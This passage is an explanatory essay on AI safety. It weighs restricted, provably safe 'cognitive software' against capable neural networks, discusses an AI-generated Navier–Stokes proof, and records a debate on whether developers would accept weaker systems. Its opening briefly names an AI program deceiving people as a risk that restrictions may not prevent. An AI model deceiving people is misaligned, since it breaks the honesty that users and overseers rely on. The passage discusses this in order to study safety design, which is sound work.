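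For AI, it is hard to find a restriction that excludes dangerous systems and still permits capable ones. Making every loop finish would not stop a program from deceiving people. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap from the AI company Conjecture, describes the aim of building "cognitive software", which would do the kind of task that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper. Such instructions are readable, but they are short because the intern already knows what an invoice is and when to ask for help. A system that replaced the intern would need that knowledge, and it would probably have to learn it.

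If proving things about a restricted system is too much work for people, AI might do it. One commenter thought the early plan to prove an AI's goals safe had been hopeless without such help, but that the help now existed or nearly did. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

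A proof that nobody finds illuminating could still be enough for safety, as long as people can trust the check and understand exactly what the proof establishes. The Navier–Stokes equations are exactly defined, so people can understand what a theorem about them establishes. A theorem that an AI will not harm anyone would need an equally exact definition of harm, which brings back the problem of connecting a goal to the world. Proving that a program never sends data to the internet would be easier, because its developers can define that without learned concepts.

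The restricted system must also be good enough that developers choose it. One participant, who had worked with veterans of the expert-system boom, doubted that this was possible. Images and sound arrive as large collections of numbers, and recognising them means weighing many pieces of evidence to produce a set of probabilities. The participant argued that any system that does this well will look much like a giant matrix. This explains why rules lost to statistical methods in these fields, but it doesn't rule out a restricted kind of matrix, such as OpenAI's sparse networks. However, those networks require so much computation that they are hard to choose over dense ones.

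Another participant replied that developers could agree to use the less effective method if the better one is likely to kill everyone. A restricted system would then only need to be useful, even if it fell short of the best unrestricted ones. But the agreement would have to include every developer able to build the stronger system. The participant who favoured matrices did not expect logic-based systems to work even with decades of further research.
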